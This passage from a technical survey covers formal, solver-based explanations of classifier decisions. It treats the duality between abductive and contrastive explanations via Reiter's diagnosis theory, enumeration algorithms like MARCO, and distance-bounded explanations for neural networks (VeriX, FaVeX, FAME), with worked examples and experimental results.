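The sets of changed features are the same as the contrastive explanations, because one can always put every other feature into the support set, which reduces the guarantee to the witness alone. The new definition also allows a smaller support set, which gives a guarantee that covers more than one input.

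The algorithm first finds a contrastive explanation and then an abductive explanation for its witness. It starts with every feature free and tries to fix them one by one at their actual values. If the solver can still find an input with another class, the feature stays fixed and that input becomes the new witness. Otherwise, the feature must stay free. The algorithm then fixes all features at the witness's values and tries to free, one by one, the features that still have their original values. Each one stays free if the witness's class is still guaranteed. For the input (1, 0, 0), with x3 tested first, the algorithm runs as follows.

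| Step | Feature tested | Held | Free | Solver's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x3 | x3 = 0 | x1, x2 | class 1 at (1, 1, 0) | fix x3 |
| 2 | x2 | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | x1 | always class 0 | x2 must change |
| 3 | x1 | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | x2 | class 1 at (1, 1, 0) | fix x1 |
| 4 | x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | x1 | class 0 at (0, 1, 0) | x1 joins the support |
| 5 | x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | x3 | always class 1 | x3 is free |

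The second part never tests x2, the changed feature. It doesn't have to, because Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation of the witness contains all the changed features. Suppose some set of features guaranteed the witness's class but left out a changed feature. Take the input that has the witness's values on that set and the original values everywhere else. The set guarantees that this input has the witness's class. But this input differs from the original only in some of the changed features, not all of them, so a smaller set of changes would have been enough, which contradicts the minimality of the contrastive explanation. The other features in the abductive explanation are the support set. The witness agrees with the original input on those features, so keeping them at the witness's values means leaving them as they are.

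Each part needs at most one solver query per feature, and neither uses a distance measure. Between the two parts, the algorithm can also look for a better witness that changes the same features but lies further from the boundary between the classes.

### The experiment

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features, taking at most 200 records from each, for a total of 3,755 predictions. They trained a boosted tree model with 50 trees per class and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units on each dataset. Each explanation had a five-minute time limit.

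They could try closest-world explanations only on the trees, because a tree's thresholds divide each continuous feature into finitely many intervals. The enumeration of nearest inputs ran out of time in 428 cases. In the other 3,327, it found between 1 and 17,697 inputs, with a median of 19. With each timeout counted as 300 seconds, enumeration took 52 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 for a conjunctive explanation. The median times were much closer, at 2.2 and 0.5 seconds. Enumeration is therefore usually practical on models of this size, but its running time is unpredictable.

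They also compared their method with three programs that return a single input of a different class. DiCE, in the version they used, samples inputs at random and then undoes unnecessary changes. Growing Spheres samples from wider and wider rings around the instance. Wachter and colleagues' method searches by optimization, keeping the total size of the changes small. The table counts only points whose class the researchers confirmed by running the model.

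| Model | Method | Confirmed points | Features changed (mean) | Conjunctive explanation changes no more features | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 87.2% | 0.5 s |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 95.3% | 5.5 s |
| Trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 100% | 41.1 s |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 79.9% | 0.4 s |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 97.2% | 27.6 s |
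| Networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 99.7% | 4.2 s |

The conjunctive explanations changed 2.0 features on average for the trees and 2.1 for the networks, with a median of 1 for both, and took 2.1 and 0.3 seconds. Their large advantage over Wachter's method means little because that method wasn't designed to change few features, and Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. DiCE is the serious competitor, with practically the same average on the networks and clearly better results on two datasets. On the 58-feature "promoters" data, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the conjunctive explanations changed 6.1. This can happen because the conjunctive explanations are only subset-minimal.

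DiCE provides no guarantee beyond the point it returns. One could be added afterwards by computing an abductive explanation for that point. When Ignatiev and colleagues did this for the trees, the abductive explanation left out at least one of the changed features for 22.6% of DiCE's points and 99.2% of Wachter's. By the argument above, at least one suggested change in each of those cases was unnecessary.

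### Changes nobody can make

The definition of a contrastive explanation does not distinguish features a person can control from those she can't, so the shortest explanation may consist entirely of features she can't control. Alice cannot act on "be male", for example. Cheon and colleagues give an example in which the most accurate model approves only applicants who are under 60 and have savings of at least $60,000. For a 65-year-old with enough savings, the only contrastive explanation is age. For a 65-year-old without enough savings, it is age and savings together, so saving more would not be enough to get her approved.

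Importance scores have the same problem. US lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and Cheon and colleagues write that many lenders choose them with SHAP or similar scores. In one example, a model trained on real credit data refused a person, and each of the four features with the highest SHAP scores either could not be changed or would not have changed the result. Changing her monthly income or whether she had multiple credit lines could have reversed the refusal, but neither feature was among the four.

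Formal methods can remedy this by holding age and other unchangeable features at their actual values and restricting the rest to feasible values. The solver will then either find a change the applicant could make or prove that there is none. Amgoud and Cooper treat the possibility of finding no answer as a drawback of requiring actionable changes. For the applicant, it may be the most useful result, since she then knows to contest the decision instead of trying to satisfy the model. But someone has to state the constraints correctly, and they can be intricate. For example, a longer account history also means a higher age.

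An explanation that nobody can act on may still be evidence of discrimination. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when some contrastive explanation of it contains only protected features. Alice's refusal meets this test. The test applies to one decision at a time, so it would not flag the admission of Susan, the student from a rich town whose good grades would have secured her a place anyway, even though her abductive explanations exposed the classifier's bias.

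### Few changes, many conditions

For the networks, the typical conjunctive explanation changes one feature and requires 17 others to stay unchanged. The average support set has 20.6 features, slightly more than the 19.7 in an ordinary abductive explanation for these networks. The advice "change this one thing" is short only because it omits these conditions. For the trees, the support sets are much smaller, averaging 8.2 features, and 58.3% of all features are free.

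For 21.8% of the network explanations, every unchanged feature was in the support set, so the guarantee covered only the witness and was no stronger than a single point from DiCE. A long support set is also hard to satisfy in practice. If it includes the applicant's age in years, the guarantee may lapse before she finishes paying off a debt. Widening each supported value into a range, as Izza and colleagues did for abductive explanations, might help, but the experiment did not include this.

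The choice of witness affects how many conditions are necessary, and a smaller change can require more of them. Suppose that in the two-pair network a1 and b1 are both at 0.5 and the second pair is off. The total is 1 and the decision is 0, and raising a2 alone can change it. If a2 rises only to 0.5, the total reaches the threshold of 1.5, so a1 and b1 must both stay where they are. If a2 rises to 1, the total is 2, and b1 could fall to 0 without altering the new decision, so a1 is the only support needed.

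In the experiment, about a third of the original witnesses for the networks lay almost on the boundary. Moving the witnesses away from it, while changing the same features, reduced the average support set from 20.6 features to 19.3 and the share of explanations that covered only the witness from 21.8% to 11.8%. This added about four milliseconds of computation per instance, but the person who has to make the change may need to make a larger one.

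## Why the two kinds of explanation determine each other, and how all of them are listed

The complete list of a decision's abductive explanations determines its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The theorem behind this is older than the formal study of classifiers and comes from research on finding the faulty parts of a machine.

### Faulty circuits

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, considered a system whose design we know and whose behaviour conflicts with that design. The task is to work out which components may be faulty using only the design and the observed behaviour, without statistics about which parts usually fail.

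Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the example of a circuit with two gates. The And-gate A outputs 1 if its inputs a and b are both 1. The Or-gate O receives A's output and a third input c, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. When a and c are 1 and b is 0, the circuit outputs 0, although it should output 1 because c is 1.

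A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what we observed. Here {O} is a conflict set, because a working Or-gate would output 1 whatever A does. A diagnosis is a subset-minimal set of components whose faults could account for the observation if all the others worked. The only diagnosis here is {O}. Faults in both gates would also account for the output, but {A, O} is not minimal because it contains {O}.

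In this case the conflict and the diagnosis are the same set, which hides the difference between them. Suppose instead that a and b are 1, c is 0 and the circuit still outputs 0. Now A and O cannot both be working, but either could be faulty. There is one minimal conflict, {A, O}, and two diagnoses, {A} and {O}.

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. For the digits 1, 0 and 1 it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it gives the opposite. Gates X1 and X2 together produce the sum digit, so they can't both be working, and {X1, X2} is a conflict. The wrong carry yields a second conflict, {X1, A2, O1}. A fault in X1 alone could explain both errors. If X1 works, X2 must be faulty, and so must A2 or O1. The diagnoses are therefore {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are the minimal hitting sets of the two conflicts. Reiter proved that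 the diagnoses are always the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A diagnosis must include a gate from every conflict, because the gates in a conflict can't all be working.

### From gates to features

In logical terms, each assumption that a gate works is a constraint we can remove, while the design and the observation are fixed constraints. Together, these constraints are inconsistent, meaning that nothing satisfies them all. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a subset-minimal set of removable constraints that is inconsistent with the fixed ones. A minimal correction subset is a subset-minimal set of removable constraints whose removal makes the rest consistent.

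A classifier that works as designed has no such inconsistency, so Ignatiev and colleagues create one in their 2020 paper on "why" and "why not" explanations. Their fixed constraint is that the network gives a class other than the actual one. For each feature, they add a removable constraint that the feature has its actual value. No input can satisfy all of these constraints, because only the instance itself has all the actual values, and the network gives it the actual class.

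| Faulty circuit | Constraints | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Design and observation | Fixed constraints | "The network gives another class" |
| "This gate works" | Removable constraint | "This feature has its actual value" |
| Minimal conflict | Minimal unsatisfiable subset | Abductive explanation |
| Diagnosis | Minimal correction subset | Contrastive explanation |

An abductive explanation guarantees the decision because its feature values are inconsistent with any other class, so every input with those values gets the actual class. If removing the constraints on some features restores consistency, then some input gets another class while keeping all the other feature values, so changing those features can change the decision.

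### The proof

The abductive explanations of a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues derive this duality theorem from Reiter's theorem, but it also has a short direct proof. The first step is to show that a set of features X guarantees the class exactly when X shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation.

Suppose X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then the witness for Y has the same values as the instance on every feature in X but gets a different class, so X does not guarantee the instance's class.

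Now suppose X does not guarantee the class. Then some input agrees with the instance on X but gets another class. This input differs from the instance only on features outside X, so changing those features can change the decision. Discarding the unnecessary ones leaves a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with X.

The sets that guarantee the class are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the subset-minimal ones are the abductive explanations. The other half of the theorem, that the contrastive explanations are the subset-minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, follows in the same way. If a set of features Y shares no feature with some abductive explanation, changing Y leaves that explanation's values in place, so the class stays the same. Conversely, if changing Y cannot change the class, the features outside Y guarantee it, so they include an abductive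 explanation that shares no feature with Y.

In the two-pair example, the contrastive explanations are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}. A minimal hitting set takes one input from each, which gives the four abductive explanations {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {b1, a2} and {b1, b2}. Conversely, a set that hits all four but omits a1 must contain both a2 and b2 to hit {a1, a2} and {a1, b2}, and the same holds if it omits b1. The only minimal hitting sets are therefore {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}.

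A feature can therefore change the decision by itself exactly when it belongs to every abductive explanation. Greg, the college applicant with poor grades, had two abductive explanations for his admission, the exam with his earlier application and the exam with his work experience. The exam is in both, so failing it would have been enough to get him refused. The other contrastive explanation consists of the earlier application and the work experience, because without the exam, it needs both to include a feature from each abductive explanation.

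The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, but it assumes that the foil is "any other class". If someone instead asks why a picture is a beetle and not a spider, the contrastive explanations are dual to the sets of features that guarantee "not a spider", which may be smaller than the sets that guarantee "beetle".

### Listing every explanation

Reiter's method for listing diagnoses builds a tree. A theorem prover supplies one conflict, the tree branches on each of its members, and on each branch the prover looks for another conflict that the branch has not yet hit. A branch that hits every conflict gives a diagnosis, provided it contains no smaller diagnosis. For the full adder, five calls to the prover can be enough. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's original algorithm can miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version.

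Liffiton and Sakallah's *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* presents a complete method for inconsistent constraints, which first finds all the minimal correction subsets and then computes their hitting sets. This can be impractical because there may be exponentially many correction subsets, and the method produces no unsatisfiable subset until it has found them all.

The MARCO algorithm avoids the wait by finding both kinds of subset as it goes. *Enumerating Infeasibility* (Liffiton and Malik, 2013) describes how MARCO keeps a logical formula, called the map, whose solutions are the subsets it has not yet ruled out. In each round, MARCO picks one of these subsets and tests whether it is consistent. If the subset is inconsistent, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal unsatisfiable subset and removes every set containing that smaller subset from the map. If the subset is consistent,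 MARCO adds constraints until adding any other would make it inconsistent. The constraints left out form a minimal correction subset, and MARCO removes every subset of the enlarged set from the map. The search ends when the map has no solutions left. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) reports that two papers presented this algorithm independently and that it suits problems with too many subsets to list in full.

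Ignatiev and colleagues adapted the algorithm to classifiers, and Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) describe a version that uses two solvers in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*. The first solver generates a candidate, which is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far that doesn't contain any abductive explanation already found. The second solver tests whether the candidate guarantees the class. The table shows a run on the two-pair example, with inputs in the order (a1, b1, a2, b2).

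| Round | Candidate held at 1 | Verifier's answer | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | class 0 at (0, 0, 0, 0) | contrastive: {a2, b2} |
| 2 | a2 | class 0 at (0, 0, 1, 0) | contrastive: {a1, b1} |
| 3 | a1, a2 | always class 1 | abductive: {a1, a2} |
| 4 | a1, b2 | always class 1 | abductive: {a1, b2} |
| 5 | b1, a2 | always class 1 | abductive: {b1, a2} |
| 6 | b1, b2 | always class 1 | abductive: {b1, b2} |
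| 7 | no candidate left | (no call) | none |

In round 1 there are no sets to hit, so the candidate is the empty set. The verifier's counterexample shows that changing all four inputs can overturn the decision, but some changes may be unnecessary, so the algorithm tries setting the inputs back to 1, one at a time. With a1 back at 1, the verifier still finds a counterexample, in which a2 and b2 are 0, so a1 stays at 1. The same happens with b1. With a2 back at 1 as well, the total is always 2 and the verifier proves that the class cannot change, so a2 must remain free. The same is true of b2, which leaves {a2, b2}.

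The next candidate must contain an input from that set, and the first solver proposes {a2}. The verifier finds a counterexample with a1 and b1 at 0. The algorithm again tries to restore the inputs outside the candidate. Restoring a1 or b1 would guarantee class 1, so both stay free, but b2 can return to 1. The new contrastive explanation is therefore {a1, b1}.

From round 3 onwards, every candidate has one input from each pair and the verifier finds no counterexample, so each candidate is an abductive explanation. None needs shrinking, because each is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far. Without any one of its inputs, it would miss one of those contrastive explanations and no longer guarantee the class. In round 7, a candidate would still need one input from each pair, but all four such combinations are already listed, so the search ends. The run took thirteen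 verifier calls: six to test candidates, four to reduce the first counterexample and three to reduce the second.

The search cannot end before it has found every explanation. A missing abductive explanation would still qualify as a candidate. If a contrastive explanation were missing, the set of features outside it would hit every contrastive explanation found so far and contain no abductive explanation, so that set or a subset of it would still qualify as a candidate.

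Ignatiev and colleagues ran the algorithm on boosted trees for six datasets and listed every explanation for every record. Five of the datasets came from their test of Anchor and LIME. The sixth, Spambase, consists of emails, each reduced to its ten most influential words.

| Dataset | Abductive per record (mean) | Contrastive per record (mean) | Solver calls (mean) | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
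| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 s | 13.1 s |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 s | 8.9 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 s | 193.0 s |
| Spambase (email) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 s | 23.1 s |

Listing all the explanations was therefore feasible for these models, although one German credit record needed 7,829 solver calls. A single call can be far slower on a neural network, and needing that many could make the method impractical.

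Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had similar success with decision lists, which are ordered lists of if–then rules. They trained 360 of these models, with up to 2,055 rules each, on 72 datasets, and listed every explanation for every record within half an hour per model. Most records had a single abductive explanation but several contrastive ones. This follows from the duality, because each minimal hitting set of a single set contains just one of its members. If five features form the only abductive explanation, each of the five is a contrastive explanation by itself.

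An incomplete list can still be informative. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted tree model to distinguish genuine handwritten digits from imitations generated by a neural network, with 80% accuracy on test images. For a genuine 6, they listed the contrastive explanations in order of size, starting with single pixels. Many of these pixels were at the edges of the image, far from the digit. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use them. By the duality theorem, a pixel that is a contrastive explanation by itself belongs to every abductive explanation of the decision, so the dependence on these pixels appears whichever abductive explanation is chosen.

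### The smallest explanation

The duality also gives a way to find a smallest abductive explanation without listing them all. Suppose the first solver always returns a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far. Every abductive explanation must also hit those sets, so none can have fewer members than the candidate. The first candidate to guarantee the class is therefore a smallest abductive explanation. In the two-pair example this happens in round 3, after two contrastive explanations. If the search runs out of time, the size of the last candidate is still a lower bound on the smallest size. Computing a smallest hitting set is hard in theory, but it involves only lists of features, not the network, and existing solvers can usually do it.

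In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) used this approach for networks that control a machine over several steps, where each action affects the next input. In GridWorld, a simulated agent moves towards a target on a ten-by-ten grid. Its network receives eight inputs: the coordinates of the agent and the target, and readings from four obstacle sensors. The networks for TurtleBot, a wheeled robot, receive nine inputs, including seven laser distance readings. All the networks were small, with two layers of 8 units for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot.

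An explanation of a run is a set of inputs, each at a particular step, whose values force the network to make the same choice at each step as it did in the run. In one GridWorld run of eight steps, with 64 input values in all, five values were enough: four from the first step and one sensor reading from the sixth.

Explaining each step separately gives a correct but unnecessarily long explanation. For example, the target in GridWorld doesn't move, so fixing its coordinates at the first step also fixes them at every later one. Joining one copy of the network per step into a single large network would avoid this redundancy, but it would make the verifier's problem much harder.

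Bassan and colleagues instead look for small contrastive sets at individual steps, which are often easy to find because networks tend to be sensitive to small changes. They then work backwards to check whether earlier steps could have led to each change, and discard the changes that could not have arisen. For example, the target's coordinates can change at the third step only if they also differ at the first two, so the contrastive set for the whole run must include the coordinates at all three steps. A smallest hitting set of the remaining contrastive sets is a smallest explanation of the run.

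They compared four methods on 931 GridWorld runs and 647 TurtleBot runs, with a time limit of three hours per step. Each method's sizes and times are averages over the runs it finished.

| Method | GridWorld: finished | Size | Time | TurtleBot: finished | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the network per step | 29.8% | 14 | 405 s | 27.1% | 6 | 2,228 s |
| Each step separately | 98.3% | 35 | 4 s | 100% | 17 | 77 s |
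| One step after another, with links between steps | 17.9% | 7 | 1,396 s | 28.8% | 6 | 637 s |
| Contrastive sets, then a hitting set | 99.7% | 7 | 39 s | 96.8% | 5 | 267 s |

Only the method based on contrastive sets was both reliable and guaranteed a smallest explanation. The joined copies' average size of 14 in GridWorld is puzzling, because the joined-copies method should also return smallest explanations and so match the last row wherever both finish. The share of finished runs is a safer basis for comparison.

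Given all the contrastive sets of a run, one can check any proposed explanation without calling the verifier, by seeing whether it includes at least one feature from each set. Bassan and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP this way. For single decisions, LIME's explanations were correct in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's in 2% and 23%. For runs of six or more steps, neither method was ever correct. The test was strict because each explanation had to have exactly as many features as the smallest correct one, so a single wrong feature made it fail.

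### Diagnoses and causes

Reiter's theory is also linked to the theory of causes. In the definition Bertossi uses, a fault in a component is an actual cause of the wrong output if there is a set of other faults, possibly empty, that does not make the output possible by itself but does once this fault is added. Those other faults form its contingency set, whose size determines a score called responsibility. Bertossi proves that a fault is an actual cause with a minimal contingency set Γ exactly when the fault and Γ together form a minimal diagnosis.

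In the full adder, a fault in X1 is therefore a cause with an empty contingency set, and a fault in X2 is a cause with either {A2} or {O1} as its contingency set. Under Halpern's later definition of an actual cause, {X2, A2} would be a single cause and X2 only part of it.

To apply diagnosis to classifiers, Bertossi treats the actual class as a malfunction and looks for the input values to blame. If blaming an input means letting it take any value, the diagnoses are the contrastive explanations and the proof still applies. In the two-pair example, each input is then a cause whose contingency set is the other input of its pair. But Bertossi's classifiers have binary inputs, and blaming an input means reversing it. The correspondence can then fail, because reversing a second input may undo the effect of reversing the first. Suppose that reversing x1 changes the class, also reversing x2 changes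 it back, and reversing all three inputs x1, x2 and x3 changes it again. Suppose also that reversing x2, x3 or both without x1 has no effect. By the definition, x3 is a cause with the contingency set {x1, x2}, yet the only minimal diagnosis is {x1}.

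## The local view: guarantees within a bounded distance of the input

Explaining one decision of a network with only 48 hidden units takes about two minutes when the proof has to cover every possible image, and networks that classify photographs can have hundreds of thousands of hidden units. The proof also has to cover images that will never occur in practice. If an explanation of a handwritten 3 leaves 300 pixels free, the class must stay the same for every combination of values in those pixels, and nearly all of these combinations look like static.

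On the local view, a reason only has to guarantee the decision for inputs close to the actual one. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, call this version "more feasible" than the one that covers all inputs. If each pixel can change only slightly, many hidden units stay on or stay off throughout the region, so the verifier has fewer combinations of on and off units to check. Researchers have also long used verifiers for this task, to find out whether a tiny change to an image could fool a network.

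### Explanations within a distance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add a distance limit ε to both definitions. A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation within distance ε if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = c

and a set Y is a weak contrastive explanation within distance ε if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) and κ(x) ≠ c

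As before, a set that satisfies its formula is an explanation if no proper subset does. The distance ‖x − v‖ can be the sum of the changes, the number of changed features or, in most work on images, the largest change to any one feature. With this last measure and ε = 0.05, all free pixels may change at once, each by up to 5% of the range from black to white.

Limiting the distance can shorten an explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva give a classifier with three real-valued features that outputs 1 when x1 lies between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. It outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1). Over all inputs, the only abductive explanation contains all three features, because a large enough x2 or x3 would overturn the decision. But if the changes to the features may add up to at most 1, then with x1 fixed at 1, x2 + x3 can reach only 3. This is less than 4, so {x1} is an explanation by itself.

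The definitions also connect explanations to adversarial examples, which here are inputs within ε of the instance that get a different class. If X is empty, the first formula means that every input within ε gets the same class, so the empty set is an abductive explanation exactly when there are no adversarial examples. If there is one, the features on which it differs from the instance form a weak contrastive explanation. A contrastive explanation is therefore a minimal set of features that can be changed to produce an adversarial example.

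Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the duality from the previous section still holds when distance is limited. For any given ε, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva found a duality between explanations and counterexamples in 2019, but it concerned combinations of feature values that force a class wherever they occur, without reference to an instance or a distance. The deletion algorithm also still works, with the verifier searching only within ε. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature it was testing, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation may contain superfluous features.

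The method was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier methods, which covered all inputs, had handled only a few tens. Explanations took longer to compute for ε = 0.1 than for ε = 0.05 because the verifier had a larger region to search. The networks have only five inputs, so the experiment tested the method's speed, not whether its explanations are short enough to read.

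### The two-pair example as ε grows

In the two-pair example all four inputs are at 1, so a limit of ε on each change means that an input can fall to 1 − ε at most. If nothing is held, each pair sums to at least 2 − 2ε. Up to ε = 0.5 that is 1 or more, and both hidden values stay at 1. Beyond 0.5 the lowest total is

(2 − 2ε) + (2 − 2ε) = 4 − 4ε

which stays at or above the threshold of 1.5 until ε reaches 0.625.

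If we hold one input at 1, say a1, then h1 is 1 whatever b1 is, and the lowest total is

1 + (2 − 2ε) = 3 − 2ε

which stays at or above 1.5 until ε reaches 0.75. Beyond that, the second pair can overturn the decision without any help from the first. Holding b1 as well as a1 makes no difference, so the explanation needs one input from each pair.

| ε | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
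|---|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | the empty set | none |
| above 0.625, up to 0.75 | {a1}, {b1}, {a2}, {b2} | {a1, b1, a2, b2} |
| above 0.75, up to 1 | {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {b1, a2}, {b1, b2} | {a1, b1}, {a2, b2} |

The network and the input are the same in every row. An analyst who chose ε = 0.6 would report that no input mattered, and one who chose 0.7 would report that any single input was enough. The pairs appear only above 0.75. At ε = 1 the limit excludes nothing, so the last row gives the explanations over all inputs.

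A set of features that guarantees the class within a larger distance also guarantees it within a smaller one, so the smallest explanation never shrinks as ε grows. An example from Huang and Marques-Silva suggests that the number of explanations can fall, although they write that it never does. The example has two features, both equal to 1. Within a distance of 0.5, the class changes only if both features fall, so holding either one fixed is enough and there are two abductive explanations. Within a distance of 1, lowering either feature to 0 changes the class, so both must be held fixed and there is only one explanation.

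### VeriX and the order of testing

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to networks for handwritten digits and for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The paper's program, also called VeriX, is designed with particular care for the traversal order, the order in which it tests the features. Features tested early are easier to drop because few others are free, so the verifier has a smaller region to check. It therefore makes sense to begin with the features that affect the decision least, because freeing them interferes least with freeing others.

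VeriX estimates each pixel's effect by setting it to zero or inverting its brightness, and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. It then tests the least sensitive pixels first. On the digits, with ε at 5%, this order gave explanations averaging 180.6 of 784 pixels, compared with 294.2 for a random order. On the traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%, the difference was smaller, at 357.0 pixels compared with 383.5.

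Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, the sampling program from the section on the logical view. They overlaid each Anchors explanation on other images 1,000 times, and only 37 of 100 digit explanations kept the class every time. They report 100% for VeriX, but that figure comes from its proof, which covers changes of up to 5% per pixel. A new background changes pixels by much more, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

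VeriX orders pixels by the effect of changing each one completely, which is a weakness because its guarantee only concerns changes of up to ε. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects this in VeriX+. For each pixel, VeriX+ calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies by up to ε. It tests the pixels with the highest bounds first.

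De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, proposed another order, used in their program FaVeX, that ranks pixels by the margin between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival. They used the margin because a fall in the predicted class's score need not change the prediction if the rivals' scores fall too. They compared the orders using the same verifier on small networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 units. FaVeX can calculate the margins with simple bounds or with tighter, slower ones. CIFAR-10, in the last row, is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

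| Data | Units per layer | ε | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | FaVeX order, simple bounds | FaVeX order, tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1 | 91 | 72 | 71 | 80 |
| GTSRB | 10 | 0.05 | 737 | 357 | 356 | 352 |
| MNIST | 50 | 0.2 | 94 | 77 | 83 | 102 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 0.1 | 852 | 290 | 287 | 287 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2/255 | 311 | 223 | 221 | 204 |

All figures are the average number of features per explanation. Moving from the VeriX order to the VeriX+ order more than halves the average size of explanations for traffic signs, while the later refinements make little difference. On the digits, the tighter bounds gave longer explanations than the simple bounds. A better estimate of each pixel's individual effect evidently does not always produce a better order, because the pixels act together.

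### Testing pixels in batches

VeriX+ also saves time by testing pixels in batches. It frees half of them at once, and if the verifier proves that the class cannot change, it leaves them all out of the explanation after a single call. Otherwise it halves the batch and tries again. Batching doesn't change the explanation because the pixels are still processed in the same order. It saves many calls when long runs of pixels are irrelevant, but if most pixels belong in the explanation, nearly every batch fails and the extra calls are wasted. FaVeX therefore starts with batches and switches to single pixels once a pixel tested alone has failed. It also looks for each new counterexample near the previous one. On the GTSRB network with 10 units per layer, testing one feature at a time took 518 seconds per explanation, batches took 345 and FaVeX took 26.

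Time limits become a problem again with larger networks. De Palma and colleagues tried a digit network with about 230,000 ReLU units, allowing 60 seconds per verifier call and setting ε to 0.25. The standard algorithm took about four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels. It found no counterexamples, so it kept all 452 pixels only because the verifier had failed to decide.

To fix this, they let undecided pixels vary during the later tests, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On average, across only three images, the explanations grew slightly, to 457 pixels, but the program found counterexamples for 207 of them and took about 74 minutes. A reader can then distinguish the pixels that demonstrably matter, in combination with others, from the 249 that remain undecided.

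### Freeing many features at once

Testing every feature separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass would be faster still, but it gives a wrong answer in the two-pair example with ε at 1. Freeing either a1 or b1 cannot change the decision while the other stays at 1, so both pass their tests, but freeing both together can change it.

*FAME* (2026) avoids this error with a certificate that covers a whole set of features jointly. For each rival class, a bound-propagation program calculates a linear function of the input that is never below the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. As long as this function stays at or below zero, the rival cannot win. Its value at the actual input is normally negative, which leaves a budget, and each freed feature uses up a fixed amount of that budget at worst. If A is the set of freed features, the certificate is

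for every rival class i: bᵢ + (sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A) ≤ 0

where bᵢ is the value at the actual input and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add by moving within ε. Because the amounts add up, the certificate accounts for all the features changing together.

In the two-pair network with ε at 0.7, the decision changes when the outputs of the two ReLU units add up to more than 0.5. Each unit's total lies between −1 and 0.4. A straight line that rises from 0 to 0.4 over this range is never below the ReLU function, so it is an upper bound on the unit's output. Lowering an input by 0.7 raises this bound by 0.2. The certificate therefore holds with two inputs free, say a1 and b1, because they add only 0.4, but a third would bring the sum to 0.6, above the 0.5 threshold.

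That is too cautious, because we know that three inputs can vary at this distance, while the bound assumed that every input might move. If we recalculate it with b2 held at 1, the second unit stays off even when a2 falls to 0.3, so freeing a2 has no effect. Freeing b2 as well would increase the effect to 0.8, so b2 must stay fixed, and {b2} is the explanation.

FAME also works in rounds. It calculates the bounds assuming that only a limited number of further features change, frees as many features as the budgets allow, and then recalculates the bounds. With several rival classes, choosing the largest set to free is a knapsack problem, because each feature uses some of every class's budget and no budget may be exceeded. An exact solver can find the best choice, but a greedy rule is faster. For each feature, the rule calculates the largest share of any budget that the feature would use, and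 it frees the features with the smallest such shares first. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule frees the third feature and then the first. Freeing the second as well would bring the total for the first budget to 12, so the rule does not free it.

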